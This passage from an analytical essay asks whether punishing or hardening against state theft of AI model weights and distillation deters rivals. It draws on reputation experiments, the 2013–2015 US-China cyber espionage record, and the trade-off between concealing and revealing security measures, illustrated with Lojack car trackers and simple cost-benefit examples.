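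Sanctions and indictments would not produce war-weariness, but a penalty that was expensive for the United States could have a milder version of the same effect. If American firms lost their supplies of minerals in a dispute over distillation, and Congress then turned against sanctions, Beijing would learn more about the limits of American resolve than it could from an unpunished theft. Chinese officials also have much other evidence, including the Iran war. In judging whether Washington will accept heavy losses, they are likely to give more weight to how Americans respond to that war than to what happened after a break-in at a company.

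### Experiments on who gets a reputation, and for what

Historical data cannot show what would have happened if a state had stood firm, but experiments can get closer by randomly varying what people are told about a country's past. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) ran two such experiments in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, one about unnamed countries and one about a conflict between the United States and Iran. Participants expected a country that had stood firm in the past to do so again. This effect was very large even when a different leader had been in charge, and larger still under the same leader. The effect of the leader's own past was about half the size of the effect of the country's.

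Their theory is that a reputation attaches to whoever has most influence over the decision observers are trying to predict. In support of this, they found that a leader's own record mattered more to participants when the leader had more control over foreign policy. On this theory, too, a rival should judge Washington by what the Treasury and the White House do about theft, not by a private lab's security.

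A leader's domestic decisions can also shape their reputation abroad. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, and an aide to the Speaker of the House of Representatives reported that officials in Moscow were impressed. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, tested whether such decisions affect how people expect a leader to act abroad. In their main experiment, participants were more likely to expect a leader to stand firm in an international crisis if the leader had violently suppressed protests. This effect was as large as that of having fought in an earlier crisis. Bargaining hard over health care also had an effect. In a second experiment, domestic decisions again affected expectations, but no single decision had as large an effect as a leader's behavior in an earlier crisis.

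Goldfien and colleagues argue that observers learn more from a domestic choice when its costs resemble those of the later crisis, and when the leader cares enough about the issue that the choice isn't posturing. If Washington ignored a theft from an AI lab, it would avoid economic costs such as lost trade and Chinese retaliation. By this reasoning, Beijing could learn something about how Washington would behave in a dispute over tariffs or export controls, where the costs are of the same kind, but much less about whether Americans would accept thousands of deaths to defend Taiwan.

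Most participants in these experiments were members of the public reading short descriptions, and intelligence officers and heads of government may reason differently. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) saw recent books on the subject as a step towards agreement that reputation matters. But they thought scholars still knew too little about the psychology of the people who judge reputations, and could not fully explain how governments reach conclusions about each other.

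### From military disputes to stolen models

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results most strongly support the claim that letting one AI theft pass encourages the same state to attempt another. In their data, yielding did the most damage when the challenger, the defender and the issue stayed the same, as they would in a repeated theft. A new president would probably inherit the record of having yielded. Hopf's findings about Soviet leaders are compatible with this claim, because he was asking whether lessons from one region carry over to others.

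But an unpunished theft differs from the events in this research, in which a state faced a threat or a show of force and gave the challenger what it wanted, usually in full view of other governments. A thief makes no demand, so the victim has nothing to concede. The nearest equivalent would be for Washington to withdraw its July 2026 threat of sanctions under open pressure from Beijing, perhaps in return for mineral exports. The findings about yielding would apply much more directly to that public retreat than to a quiet failure to respond.

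The 60 per cent increase among onlookers depends on their knowing that a state gave way. If Chinese hackers copied a model's weights and neither government mentioned it, officials in Moscow or Pyongyang would probably not know. They do know about distillation, because American agencies have publicly accused the companies of it.

Each attempt is also minor compared with a border incident. A government might reasonably let a single theft pass because responding would do more harm than the theft did. A rival that understands this learns little about how the government would respond to something worse. But thefts can accumulate, and after the repeated distillation campaigns of 2026, it is harder for Washington to say that each one is too minor to matter.

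This research gives little support to the broad version of the argument, in which tolerated theft encourages a move against Taiwan. Taiwan is a territorial dispute, and yielding on other issues had no statistically significant effect on new territorial challenges. The estimated effect was still positive, so the data do not rule out a small one. The data also end in 2001 and include very few confrontations between nuclear powers with as much at stake as the United States and China. Still, support for the claim that an unpunished hack makes an invasion more likely has to come from evidence other than the statistics on disputes.

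Military challenges between any two given countries are rare, so it makes sense to ask whether yielding makes one twice as likely. But espionage between major powers never really stops. China would presumably keep trying to steal American technology whatever Washington had done the year before. American irresolution could therefore affect only the number of attempts, the value of the targets, and how little trouble the thieves take to hide. Statistics on the start of military disputes cannot measure any of these.

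## Did firmness reduce state hacking? The record since 2013

Between 2013 and 2015 the United States went from complaining about Chinese hackers to naming them, charging them with crimes and threatening sanctions. Over roughly the same period, detected Chinese break-ins at Western companies fell steeply. This is the closest available test of whether firmness discourages a rival state from stealing from private companies, but China was also reorganising its army and punishing corrupt officers at the time, which makes the effect of American pressure hard to isolate.

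### From exposure to an agreement

In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), based in Shanghai. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), the hackers had partly given themselves away by using the army's hacking network to check their Facebook and Twitter accounts. In May the Pentagon directly accused the Chinese military of hacking American firms. Soon afterwards Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about American spying, which made it harder for President Obama to press China over the hacking.

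The first penalty came in May 2014, when the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with stealing trade secrets from American steel, nuclear and solar companies. It had never charged foreign government personnel with hacking for commercial gain. China withdrew from a joint committee on cyber issues. Two years later, none of the five officers had appeared in an American court. In August 2014 prosecutors also charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of data on military aircraft, including the F-35, and he later pleaded guilty.

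In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking. By the end of August, newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese firms. A week before President Xi Jinping's visit that September, Obama said the planned measures would show this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset". On 25 September the two presidents promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or "knowingly support" anyone who did.

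As the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye describes in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Washington had long held that spying for military and political purposes was normal but spying to help particular companies was not. Beijing had rejected this distinction before Xi accepted it. Nye attributes the change to the embarrassment of exposure combined with the threat of sanctions. This is a convincing explanation of what Chinese leaders were willing to say in public, but it is harder to establish what their hackers did.

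### What FireEye counted

The best-known figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, a security company that had bought Mandiant. FireEye reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It identified 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 were at American organisations and 80 were in 25 other countries.

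About 60 break-ins were active in February 2013, and the monthly number peaked at just over 70 that September. FireEye dates the start of the real decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Activity also dipped just before Xi's visit, possibly to spare him bad publicity, but it was already falling.

| Date | American pressure | Changes in China | Active break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
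| February 2013 | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 | Anti-corruption drive under way | About 60 |
| September 2013 | Snowden leaks have weakened the American case | | Just over 70 |
| Mid-2014 | Charges against PLA officers and Su Bin | Xi has taken charge of a new body on internet security | Decline begins |
| Start of September 2015 | Sanctions threat, with the agreement three weeks later | Investigations of senior officers since January | 10 |
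| May 2016 | | Army reorganised the previous December | Under 10 |

FireEye's monthly figures must count each intrusion in every month that it lasted, because dozens of new break-ins a month would soon have added up to far more than 262. The monthly number could therefore fall because hackers broke in less often or because victims found and removed them sooner. FireEye also counted only successful break-ins, so the figures cannot show whether Chinese groups made fewer attempts.

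FireEye could see only what happened to its customers and to companies that called it in. Oren Falkowitz, a former NSA analyst who ran a competing firm, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?*) that this was too small a sample to establish a rise or a decline. But the director of the NSA agreed with FireEye, testifying in April 2016 that hacking from China had declined, and the head of the CIA made a similar remark that summer. FireEye also had no commercial reason to invent a decline. When it laid off about a tenth of its staff that August, its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity.

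### Why the break-ins fell

If the threat of punishment caused the fall, we would expect break-ins to drop after the threats, and to drop most in the kind of spying Washington had objected to. The timing fits the May 2014 charges much better than the threat of sanctions, because most of the decline came before the first reports that sanctions were coming. There is also some evidence that the decline was selective. Christopher Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, reports that Chinese hacking of Western companies involved in genetic research fell dramatically after the agreement, although the field remained a priority in China's five-year plan. Meanwhile, Chinese operations against political and military targets in Asia increased. Porter worked for FireEye, and his evidence on genetics comes from an internal company study.

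FireEye saw an overall decline in hacking across the United States and 25 other countries, and it is less clear why threats made on behalf of American companies should have helped victims elsewhere. Beijing may have expected other governments to follow Washington's lead, and Britain signed a similar agreement with China in October 2015.

Embarrassment doesn't explain the timing well. Mandiant's report made headlines around the world in February 2013, yet the number of active break-ins was higher seven months later. Exposure did make some hackers change their methods. After a report in late 2014 described one group's favourite tool, the group developed replacements, some designed to avoid detection, and kept using some of its old tools. The companies that Anthropic accused of distillation in February 2026 carried on in much the same way. FireEye suspects that exposure mattered more indirectly,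 by giving American officials the public support they needed to confront China.

Another possible explanation is that Xi was trying to reduce corruption in his army. Some of Unit 61398's commercial work may have been a private business. The American indictment alleges that a state-owned company hired the unit to build a "secret" database of corporate intelligence. Xi disapproved of officers with sideline businesses, and in January 2015 investigators were examining 16 senior officers for offences such as selling promotions. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping to the agreement because it wanted a modern and less corrupt army. He thought the end of commercial hacking did little harm to China as a whole but a great deal to individual companies and army units.

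This would account for the fall outside the United States, and the anti-corruption drive began early enough to have contributed. But the reorganisation that put the army's hackers under a new central command took effect only on the last day of 2015, when break-ins were already few. An internal clean-up also does not rule out American influence. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, thought it likely that Chinese leaders had told their hackers to keep stealing anything valuable but to be less obvious about it.

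If Chertoff was right, some of the theft would have continued out of sight. Greg Austin, who studies Chinese cyber policy, believes that hackers who used to copy everything and sort it later had begun to choose their targets. That would reduce the number of break-ins more than the value of what they stole. Hidden theft is hard to rule out because a successful secret operation leaves no record. In 2025 researchers found that a Chinese group called Weaver Ant had been inside an Asian telecommunications company's network for more than four years. Porter accepts that FireEye may have missed stealthier work, but he doubts that theft on the earlier scale could have continued without any security company or victim noticing.

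The hackers may also have gone elsewhere. Adam Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites figures from the Russian security company Kaspersky, which reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. If the hackers did change targets, American companies would see that as successful deterrence, but China would be no less interested in stealing.

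FireEye's observations of individual groups do not suggest a single order from the top. One group used the same tools and infrastructure against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 until June 2016. Another stopped attacking American organisations but still broke into American servers, apparently to use them as a base for operations against Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye describes the hackers as a mixture of soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, with varying ties to the government. If Beijing did decide to restrain commercial hacking, either some hackers disobeyed or Beijing did not ask all of them to stop.

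American pressure most likely hastened a change that Xi already had reasons to make. Daniel McWhorter, FireEye's chief intelligence strategist at the time, thought China could accept the agreement because it had already changed direction. The case therefore gives limited support to the deterrence argument, because a threat that may push a government to do something it half wants to do might not make it give up something it values highly.

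One episode also counts against the idea that leniency in one matter emboldens a rival in the next. Chinese hackers stole about 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, which holds files on American government employees. Officials blamed Beijing and reportedly considered retaliating, but there was no public sign that they did. Xi still gave way on commercial spying within months, which would be odd if Chinese leaders had taken the episode as general proof of American weakness. They may have recognised that Washington regards the theft of government files as ordinary espionage but was serious about commercial spying.

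### The return of Chinese hacking

In 2017 Porter described Chinese theft of American intellectual property as close to zero. But in March 2018 the Trump administration's report on Chinese trade practices, which it used to justify tariffs, concluded that the thefts had continued despite the agreement, as Asia Times reported. The two accounts may differ partly because they counted different things. Porter acknowledged that Chinese groups were still breaking into American companies that made defence or dual-use technology (useful to both soldiers and civilians), and that they were collecting business information that would probably help Chinese firms in negotiations, but he did not count this as theft of plainly civilian technology. The administration was preparing a trade dispute and had a strong incentive to count it.

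By the mid-2020s, American intelligence agencies called China the leading cyber threat to the United States and expected it to try to displace the country as the top AI power by 2030, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. The security company CrowdStrike reported a 150 per cent rise in China-linked activity in 2024 (*2025 Global Threat Report*, 2025) and a further 38 per cent rise in 2025 (*2026 Global Threat Report Executive Summary*, 2026). If CrowdStrike counted the same way each year, activity in 2025 was nearly three and a half times the 2023 level.

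In 2026, by contrast, the security firm Trellix detected 41.4 per cent less Chinese state activity between April and September, according to *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (James Coker, 2026). Trellix's researchers do not credit American firmness for the fall, but suggest that Chinese intelligence priorities may have shifted, perhaps towards Western battlefield technology. They also warn that the hackers may have become harder to detect, and note that activity rose slightly in the summer as China's coast guard stepped up its operations around Taiwan. A count of intrusions would in any case miss distillation, which was most intense in some of those months.

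None of these figures can be compared with FireEye's, which counted only confirmed break-ins. CrowdStrike and Trellix count activity of every kind, including spying on governments and telephone networks that the 2015 agreement never covered. CrowdStrike also sells protection against the threat it measures. The rise therefore does not prove that China abandoned its promise about commercial theft, but it does show that whatever restrained Chinese hackers in 2015 did not lastingly reduce state hacking as a whole.

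AI companies are now among the targets. In June 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored intrusions at technology firms to groups linked to China, and argued that the hackers were after AI capabilities that China could not build quickly enough. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes an operation that July in which hackers posed as a former White House science official and invited AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms to join an invented advisory committee on AI policy. Anyone who replied was sent a link to a page designed to steal their login details. These experts knew about American policy and probably had no access to a model's weights, so the operation was closer to traditional political spying than to industrial theft.

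On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several American government agencies. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), the systems included sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, and the hackers used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks. Few organisations are better placed to draw on American retaliation than these two. If the suspicion is right, neither their defences nor the prospect of retaliation was enough to prevent an attack on such valuable targets.

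### Threats without better locks

The events of 2013 to 2015 tested the effects of exposure and threatened punishment, but the fifth premise of the argument about AI labs also depends on hardening. FireEye does not list improved defences among its reasons for the decline. However, many companies presumably tightened their security after Mandiant's report, which could have lowered FireEye's count even if the hackers were trying as hard as ever.

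There are hints that defences redirect hackers. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report Wrapped* (2026) describes attackers who move through cloud services, staff accounts and unmanaged devices to "stay off well-protected endpoints", meaning computers monitored by security software. This displacement happens within a single organisation. If a lab protected its servers but neglected its researchers' phones, attackers would probably turn to the phones.

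In one FireEye case, a state-backed group broke into an American software company in December 2012, returned in 2014 to package up data on navigation projects, and came back in early 2016 to look at files from the same project. The case shows that a group can keep returning to one target for more than three years, which is a long time in AI development. The company may not have improved its defences much in the meantime, so the case doesn't show that hardening would have failed.

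Nye thinks good defences mainly remove the weaker attackers. He expects the military and intelligence services of a major power to get through most defences, but stopping everyone else lets the government concentrate on the few who remain. Defences can also use up an attacker's time and money, which is c in the earlier calculation. For AI labs, this implies that moderate security improvements might end attempts by criminals and smaller states long before they visibly affected China's.

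The 2015 agreement dealt with theft for commercial advantage, the kind least like the theft of a frontier model. Chinese groups kept stealing technology with military uses, which both governments treated as normal spying. FireEye found it hard to classify the theft of something like navigation software, which might serve an army or a manufacturer. A frontier model has more military uses than navigation software, so Beijing could steal one without admitting that it had broken the agreement.

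### Whether spying can be deterred at all

Nye argues that whether deterrence works depends on "who and what", so it may work against some actors and actions but not others. He lists four ways to discourage a hostile act, including the familiar two, punishment and denial. A state may also hold back because an attack would damage an economy that its own depends on, which he calls entanglement, or because it would lose respect abroad for breaking a norm. North Korea trades little with anyone, so it has less to fear from entanglement than China does.

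The 2015 agreement combined a threat with a norm, and Nye thinks its clarity was useful in itself, because Xi's promise gave other governments a standard to hold him to. Washington could ask for the norm because it said it did not spy for commercial gain. It would have a weaker case if it asked China to treat foreign AI models as off limits to spies, unless American agencies were prepared to leave Chinese models alone.

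Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American scholars of cyber strategy, doubt that any form of deterrence suits this kind of activity. They argue that networks keep states in constant contact, and that each state can always gain a little by intruding on the others without coming close to war. Deterrence works only if the opponent refrains from acting, which they think no state in that position will do. They recommend contesting the intrusions continuously. American policy moved in this direction in 2018 with a doctrine called persistent engagement, which *Deterring Cyber Coercion* (Blagden 2020) describes as a continuous cycle of tracking threats and taking offensive action against them.

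If Fischerkeller and Harknett are right, the deterrence argument about AI labs is mistaken about what firmness can achieve, because Washington might limit how much its rivals stole but could not persuade them to stop trying. The best evidence against the strong version of their view is that at least one large category of hacking shrank after 2014. The later rise fits their view better, as does China's uninterrupted spying on governments.

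Blagden argues that any study of cases will understate how often deterrence works, because attacks that never happen leave no evidence. He thinks deterrence helps explain why major powers have not used their most destructive cyber weapons on each other. Nye quotes a similar view from the political scientist Jon Lindsay, that deterrence "works where it is needed most" and usually fails elsewhere. The theft of a model's weights is hard to place in either category. Like the spying that states tolerate, it destroys nothing and kills nobody, but the loss could matter more than many acts of sabotage.

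Blagden's main argument is about coercion and does not apply well to theft. He contends that a victim can retaliate even against an anonymous attacker, because anyone who uses a cyberattack to force a policy change reveals what they want, and the victim can then strike at that interest. A thief who steals a model makes no demand, and several governments would like a copy.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan defend a form of denial in which the defending state adds to the target's own security by disrupting the attackers' ability to operate, so that each attempt takes more work. Nye mentions a simple version that works without knowing who the attacker is. A victim can publish the malicious code, so that software makers fix the flaws it exploits and the attacker loses a tool that may have cost millions to develop.

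The United States tried something similar in August 2026, when the Justice Department and the FBI seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms. American officials said a Chinese state-sponsored group had built the platforms to attack critical infrastructure and other sensitive networks. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (David Jones, 2026) reports that the campaign had gone on for years and had used compromised internet-connected devices. The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the American statement lacked evidence and called the United States the world's largest "hacking empire", according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The seizures deprived the hackers of their infrastructure whether or not Beijing admitted anything, but domains are cheap to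 replace, so American agencies would have to keep finding new ones to make attacks harder for long.

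## Why defences that must stay hidden struggle to deter

Deterrence by denial works only if a thief believes an attempt would probably fail. A lab therefore has to convince foreign governments that its model weights are well guarded, but the details that would convince them may also show them how to succeed. The Justice Department, by contrast, lost nothing by announcing its domain seizures in August 2026, because it already held the domains. A lab that keeps quiet about strong defences can still stop thieves, but it gives them little reason not to try.

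### The conceal-or-reveal choice

Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) describes the same problem in military planning. It uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for measures that work only, or much better, while the opponent does not know how they operate. For example, the United States has reportedly tried to disable North Korean missiles before launch with cyber and electronic attacks, and North Korea could fix the weaknesses these exploited if it knew what they were. A new tank, by contrast, is still useful after the enemy has heard about it.

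The title refers to Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks. The machine works, but it deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it when a rogue American general attacks. They could easily have fixed this, since announcing the machine would not have made it less effective. Green and Long are interested in the harder case, where announcing a capability does make it less effective.

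During the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviet Union would find a countermeasure, such as making its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, the Soviets responded, and the United States needed years to recover part of its lost advantage.

A government might announce what it can do without explaining how. Green and Long expect the adversary to doubt such a claim, much as an American general in the film dismisses the machine as "an obvious commie trick". James Holmes of the Naval War College, reviewing their later work, recalls Henry Kissinger's formula, in which deterrence is the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both (Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*). Because the terms multiply, a strong defence that nobody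 believes in has no deterrent value.

Green and Long suggest two tests for deciding whether to reveal a capability: whether its owner could replace it, and how easily the adversary could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, to disrupt Soviet command of its forces, including nuclear ones. Nothing else could do the same job, and the Soviets could have repaired the weakness fairly easily, so Washington had good reason to keep the programme secret. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet communications to prove that Moscow was lying about it. The source of the intercepts was useful but replaceable. Changing codes and procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet air defence forces, and they were likely to resist a major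 overhaul.

*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that others were too quick to assume that military capabilities that depend on secrecy should stay hidden. Secrecy matters most when war is close, but in a long peacetime competition, the political gain from impressing a rival can be worth some loss of military advantage. Green and Long expect states to reveal a capability more often when they could duplicate it and doubt that the adversary could respond. Their study of Cold War submarine tracking fits these predictions, though it is a single case.

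David Allison and Stephen Herzog, in an exchange with Green and Long published as *Correspondence* (2020), argued that revealing a capability also risks spreading the technology to countries the state never meant to impress. For AI labs, this risk depends on what they reveal. If Chinese companies copied an American method of guarding weights, American intelligence would lose the most. A detailed account of how a test team broke into a lab would be more dangerous, because criminals and smaller states could use it against any lab with similar systems.

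Some of a lab's defences would still work if a rival knew about them. An intruder who knows that a data centre limits how much data can leave still has to get terabytes of weights past the limit. Other defences depend on surprise, such as the patterns of behaviour that set off an alarm, the names of employees under investigation or the location of decoy files. An alarm rule is easy for a lab to rewrite, but it is also easy for a rival that has read it to avoid. Even a sturdy defence is somewhat weaker once a rival knows about it. If three people must approve any transfer of the weights, a foreign service that learns who they are can try to bribe them.

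### How much a lab can afford to disclose

An invented example shows when disclosure is worthwhile despite this drawback. A model is worth 100 to a rival, an attempt to steal it costs 20, and nobody punishes the thief. By the cost-benefit formula, the rival attacks whenever it believes its chance of success is above 0.2. The true chance is 0.5 against an ordinary lab and 0.05 against a hardened one.

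| What the rival believes about a lab | Chance of success | Average gain from an attempt | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is ordinary | 0.5 | 30 | Attacks |
| It may be either, and half of labs are hardened | 0.275 | 7.5 | Attacks |
| It may be either, and three quarters are hardened | 0.1625 | −3.75 | Stays away |
| It is hardened, and disclosure has helped a little | 0.15 | −5 | Stays away |
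| It is hardened, and disclosure has helped a lot | 0.3 | 10 | Attacks |

A rival that cannot tell which labs are hardened judges them all by the average chance of success. If it believes that a share h are hardened, that chance is 0.5(1 − h) + 0.05h, which falls below 0.2 only when h is more than two thirds. If it believes half are hardened, it attacks them all, including those where its chance is only 0.05. The hardened labs' security usually protects their weights but doesn't deter the attack.

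A hardened lab that describes its defences well enough to be believed may also give the rival's hackers some useful information. If their chance of success rises from 0.05 to 0.15, an attempt still loses money on average, so the rival stays away and the lab is safer, even though it is three times easier to rob. If the chance rises to 0.3, the rival attacks and succeeds six times as often as it would have without the description. The lab does worst if the rival had believed that three quarters of labs were hardened and was leaving them all alone, because the description then brings back an attack that secrecy had been preventing.

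A government that reliably punished theft would make it safer for labs to be open about their security. If the rival expected an attempt to bring penalties worth 15 on average, it would attempt the theft only if its chance of success were above 0.35, and it would still be deterred if the lab released the more damaging description of its defences.

Disclosure also affects the labs that stay silent. If eight of ten labs are hardened and the rival knows only that proportion, it leaves all ten alone. If the eight then prove their strength, the rival knows that the other two have only ordinary security and attacks them, with an even chance of success against each. The eight gain nothing, since nobody was attacking them, and the country can now expect to lose one model.

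The rival may also learn from its own failures. Suppose it starts out believing that half of labs are hardened. After one failed attempt on a lab, it should put the probability that this lab is hardened at about 66 per cent, just short of the two thirds that would deter it. After a second failure the figure is 78 per cent, and the rival gives up. A hidden defence can therefore deter eventually, but the lab must first survive two attempts, which together carry an almost 10 per cent chance that its model is stolen. A real intelligence service would probably persist longer, because even a failed attempt can teach it something about the lab's network.

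### Why a lab's own assurance carries little weight

The simplest disclosure, a statement that the lab is well defended, would reveal nothing useful to an intruder but would not be persuasive. If such statements deterred thieves, ordinary labs would have even more reason to make them than hardened labs, because an attempt on an ordinary lab is ten times as likely to succeed. Every lab would then make the same statement, and the rival would be no better able to tell them apart. Persuasive evidence has to be something an ordinary lab could not easily produce, which is the idea behind costly signals.

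A lab could try to deter theft by visibly spending a lot on security, but this can suggest weakness as well as strength. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, models a defender who must divide resources among several sites before an attacker, such as a terrorist group, chooses where to strike. Only the defender knows how vulnerable each site is. Spending more on a very vulnerable site reduces the expected loss from an attack there, but may also draw an attack by revealing that the site is vulnerable.

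Powell finds that whether a defender should spend more on its vulnerable sites, at the risk of revealing that they are weak, depends on how much good a little extra spending does there. If it does no more good than at stronger sites, secrecy usually matters more, and the defender should allocate resources the same way whichever sites are weak. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) interpret this as a form of secrecy, because the attacker learns nothing from watching where the money goes. If extra spending does more good at the vulnerable sites, protecting them may be worth revealing that they are weak.

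Both results are relevant to government help for AI labs. A rival that saw federal security teams arrive at one company might conclude that the company was vulnerable. The government could avoid this by offering the same help to every frontier lab. But help probably does the most good at poorly defended labs, which may still lack fairly basic protections, so there is also a case for helping them openly. Powell's model has a single defender who makes all the decisions, whereas AI companies compete, and a hardened lab has a commercial reason to advertise its security to customers even if this exposes its competitors.

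### The car trackers that thieves could not see

Car theft provides good evidence that hidden defences can deter. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. If the owner reports the car stolen, the police switch it on remotely and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside shows that the car has one, so a driver who buys Lojack is no less likely to have the car stolen. Police recover 95 per cent of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with about 60 per cent of stolen cars overall.

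Visible defences such as barbed wire and deadbolts may simply send criminals to a neighbour without them. If criminals cannot tell who has protection, they have to treat every target as risky, and everyone benefits. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied this effect using Lojack, a hidden tracking device for cars. They found that after Lojack entered American cities, car theft fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of the state, with no appreciable change in other crimes. In Boston the rate fell by half, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). Every three devices in a central city prevented about one theft a year.

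These effects seem very large for a device that only about 2 per cent of cars carried. Part of the explanation is that car thieves steal repeatedly. *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, gives the example of a chop shop, a garage that dismantles stolen cars for parts. If 3 per cent of cars have transmitters, a shop that takes in 50 stolen cars a year has a 78 per cent chance of receiving at least one car with a transmitter, and the police can follow the signal to the shop. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops. The arrest rate was also three times as high for thefts of cars with Lojack. According to the slides, crime rates were changing rapidly during these years, which makes it harder to isolate the device's effect.

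Ford installed the same technology, Lojack, in certain new models in four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) estimates that this cut the risk of theft for the protected cars by 48 per cent, or about 119 thefts a year. About 22 of those thefts moved to other states, where thieves took the same models without Lojack. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere, so the size of the displacement is less certain than the drop in theft.

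In the American programme, thieves knew that some cars had transmitters but not which ones, while in the Mexican programme they knew which models had them but still had to find the transmitter inside the car. Both programmes reduced theft, and the Mexican one shows that a defender can announce a protection and still benefit from hiding how to defeat it. Lojack put no stickers on protected cars. The company sells recovery rather than deterrence, and a warned thief might make recovery harder.

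### What would have to hold for AI labs

Lojack deterred thieves who stole many cars, faced prison if caught and knew that some cars carried hidden transmitters. A state planning to steal a frontier model, by contrast, has only a few labs to target, and its intelligence service can spend a year studying one before it acts. The state also needs to succeed only once, so a small risk of being caught does not build up over repeated thefts as it does for a car thief.

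The punishment would have to be enormous to make up for this. In the invented example, an attempt on an ordinary lab earns the rival 30 on average. If only 2 per cent of attempts ran into a hidden tracker that exposed the thief, the penalty would have to be more than 1,500, or fifteen times the value of the model, to deter a single attempt. Prison may well be that bad for a car thief, but no sanction the United States has threatened comes close. Exposing the thief also would not undo the theft, because a state that had copied a model's weights would still have them, whereas the police can return a stolen car to its owner.

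For hidden protection to deter rivals, they would also have to know it was common. American car thieves could learn about Lojack from other thieves who went to prison. A foreign intelligence service hears less about other services' failures, and labs have commercial reasons to keep quiet about break-ins, even failed ones. Without a penalty, the rival in the example would be deterred only if it knew that more than two thirds of labs were hardened.

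Distillation is a better match because it involves thousands of accounts and millions of requests, so even a low chance of detection on each one adds up. A distiller who knows that a provider sometimes alters its answers to suspicious accounts, but not when, has reason to distrust everything it collects. The same reasoning can apply to an intruder searching a single lab's network, who may have to open dozens of files. If 3 per cent of the files were decoys that raised an alarm, opening 50 at random would carry the same 78 per cent risk that the chop shop faced.

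The study of Lojack also suggests that companies will buy too little hidden protection. Car owners who installed the device received less than 10 per cent of the total benefit, while most went to other drivers. A hardened lab would keep more of the benefit, since its defences protect its own weights. But it gets no reward when thieves' uncertainty about defences protects its weaker competitors, and it may prefer visible security that sends thieves to them instead. This strengthens the case for public funding, especially of hidden protections.

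### Showing strength without explaining it

The simplest solution is to rely on defences that do not need to be hidden. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) describes a study of the American system that checks visitors' fingerprints at the border. Using published government data, the researchers found that terrorists could evade the system by making their fingerprints harder to read. They proposed scanning more fingers whenever the prints were poor, which would work better even if terrorists knew exactly how the system operated. Many encryption specialists similarly publish the design of their software so that others can find its faults. An AI lab could openly describe its limit on how much data can leave the building, although the people and machines that enforce the limit would remain targets.

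Outside audits could show that a lab is strong without publishing the details, and they do not have to be perfect to deter a rival. Suppose that five of the ten labs in the example are hardened, and that an auditor passes all five but also mistakenly passes one ordinary lab. A rival attacking one of the six certified labs would have a 0.125 chance of success, so it would stay away. Auditors have to be stricter when fewer labs are hardened. If only two were, audits would deter the rival only if the auditor mistakenly passed fewer than one in eight of the ordinary labs.

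An auditor gives a rival information only if it fails some labs, but those failures show the rival which labs are weak, even if the auditor publishes only the names of those that pass. The auditor could give labs time to fix their problems before publishing anything, although a rival might notice which names took longest to appear.

Shapiro and Siegel point out that publishing private owners' security failures can force them to spend more on protection. Reports by the US Government Accountability Office on poor security at nuclear power plants helped to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter rules. Shapiro and Siegel recommend disclosure when society can make better use of the information than its attackers can. This condition is easier to meet against terrorists, who have few analysts, than against a major intelligence service. Only the lab can repair its own network, and a state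 may be able to exploit a published weakness before the lab fixes it.

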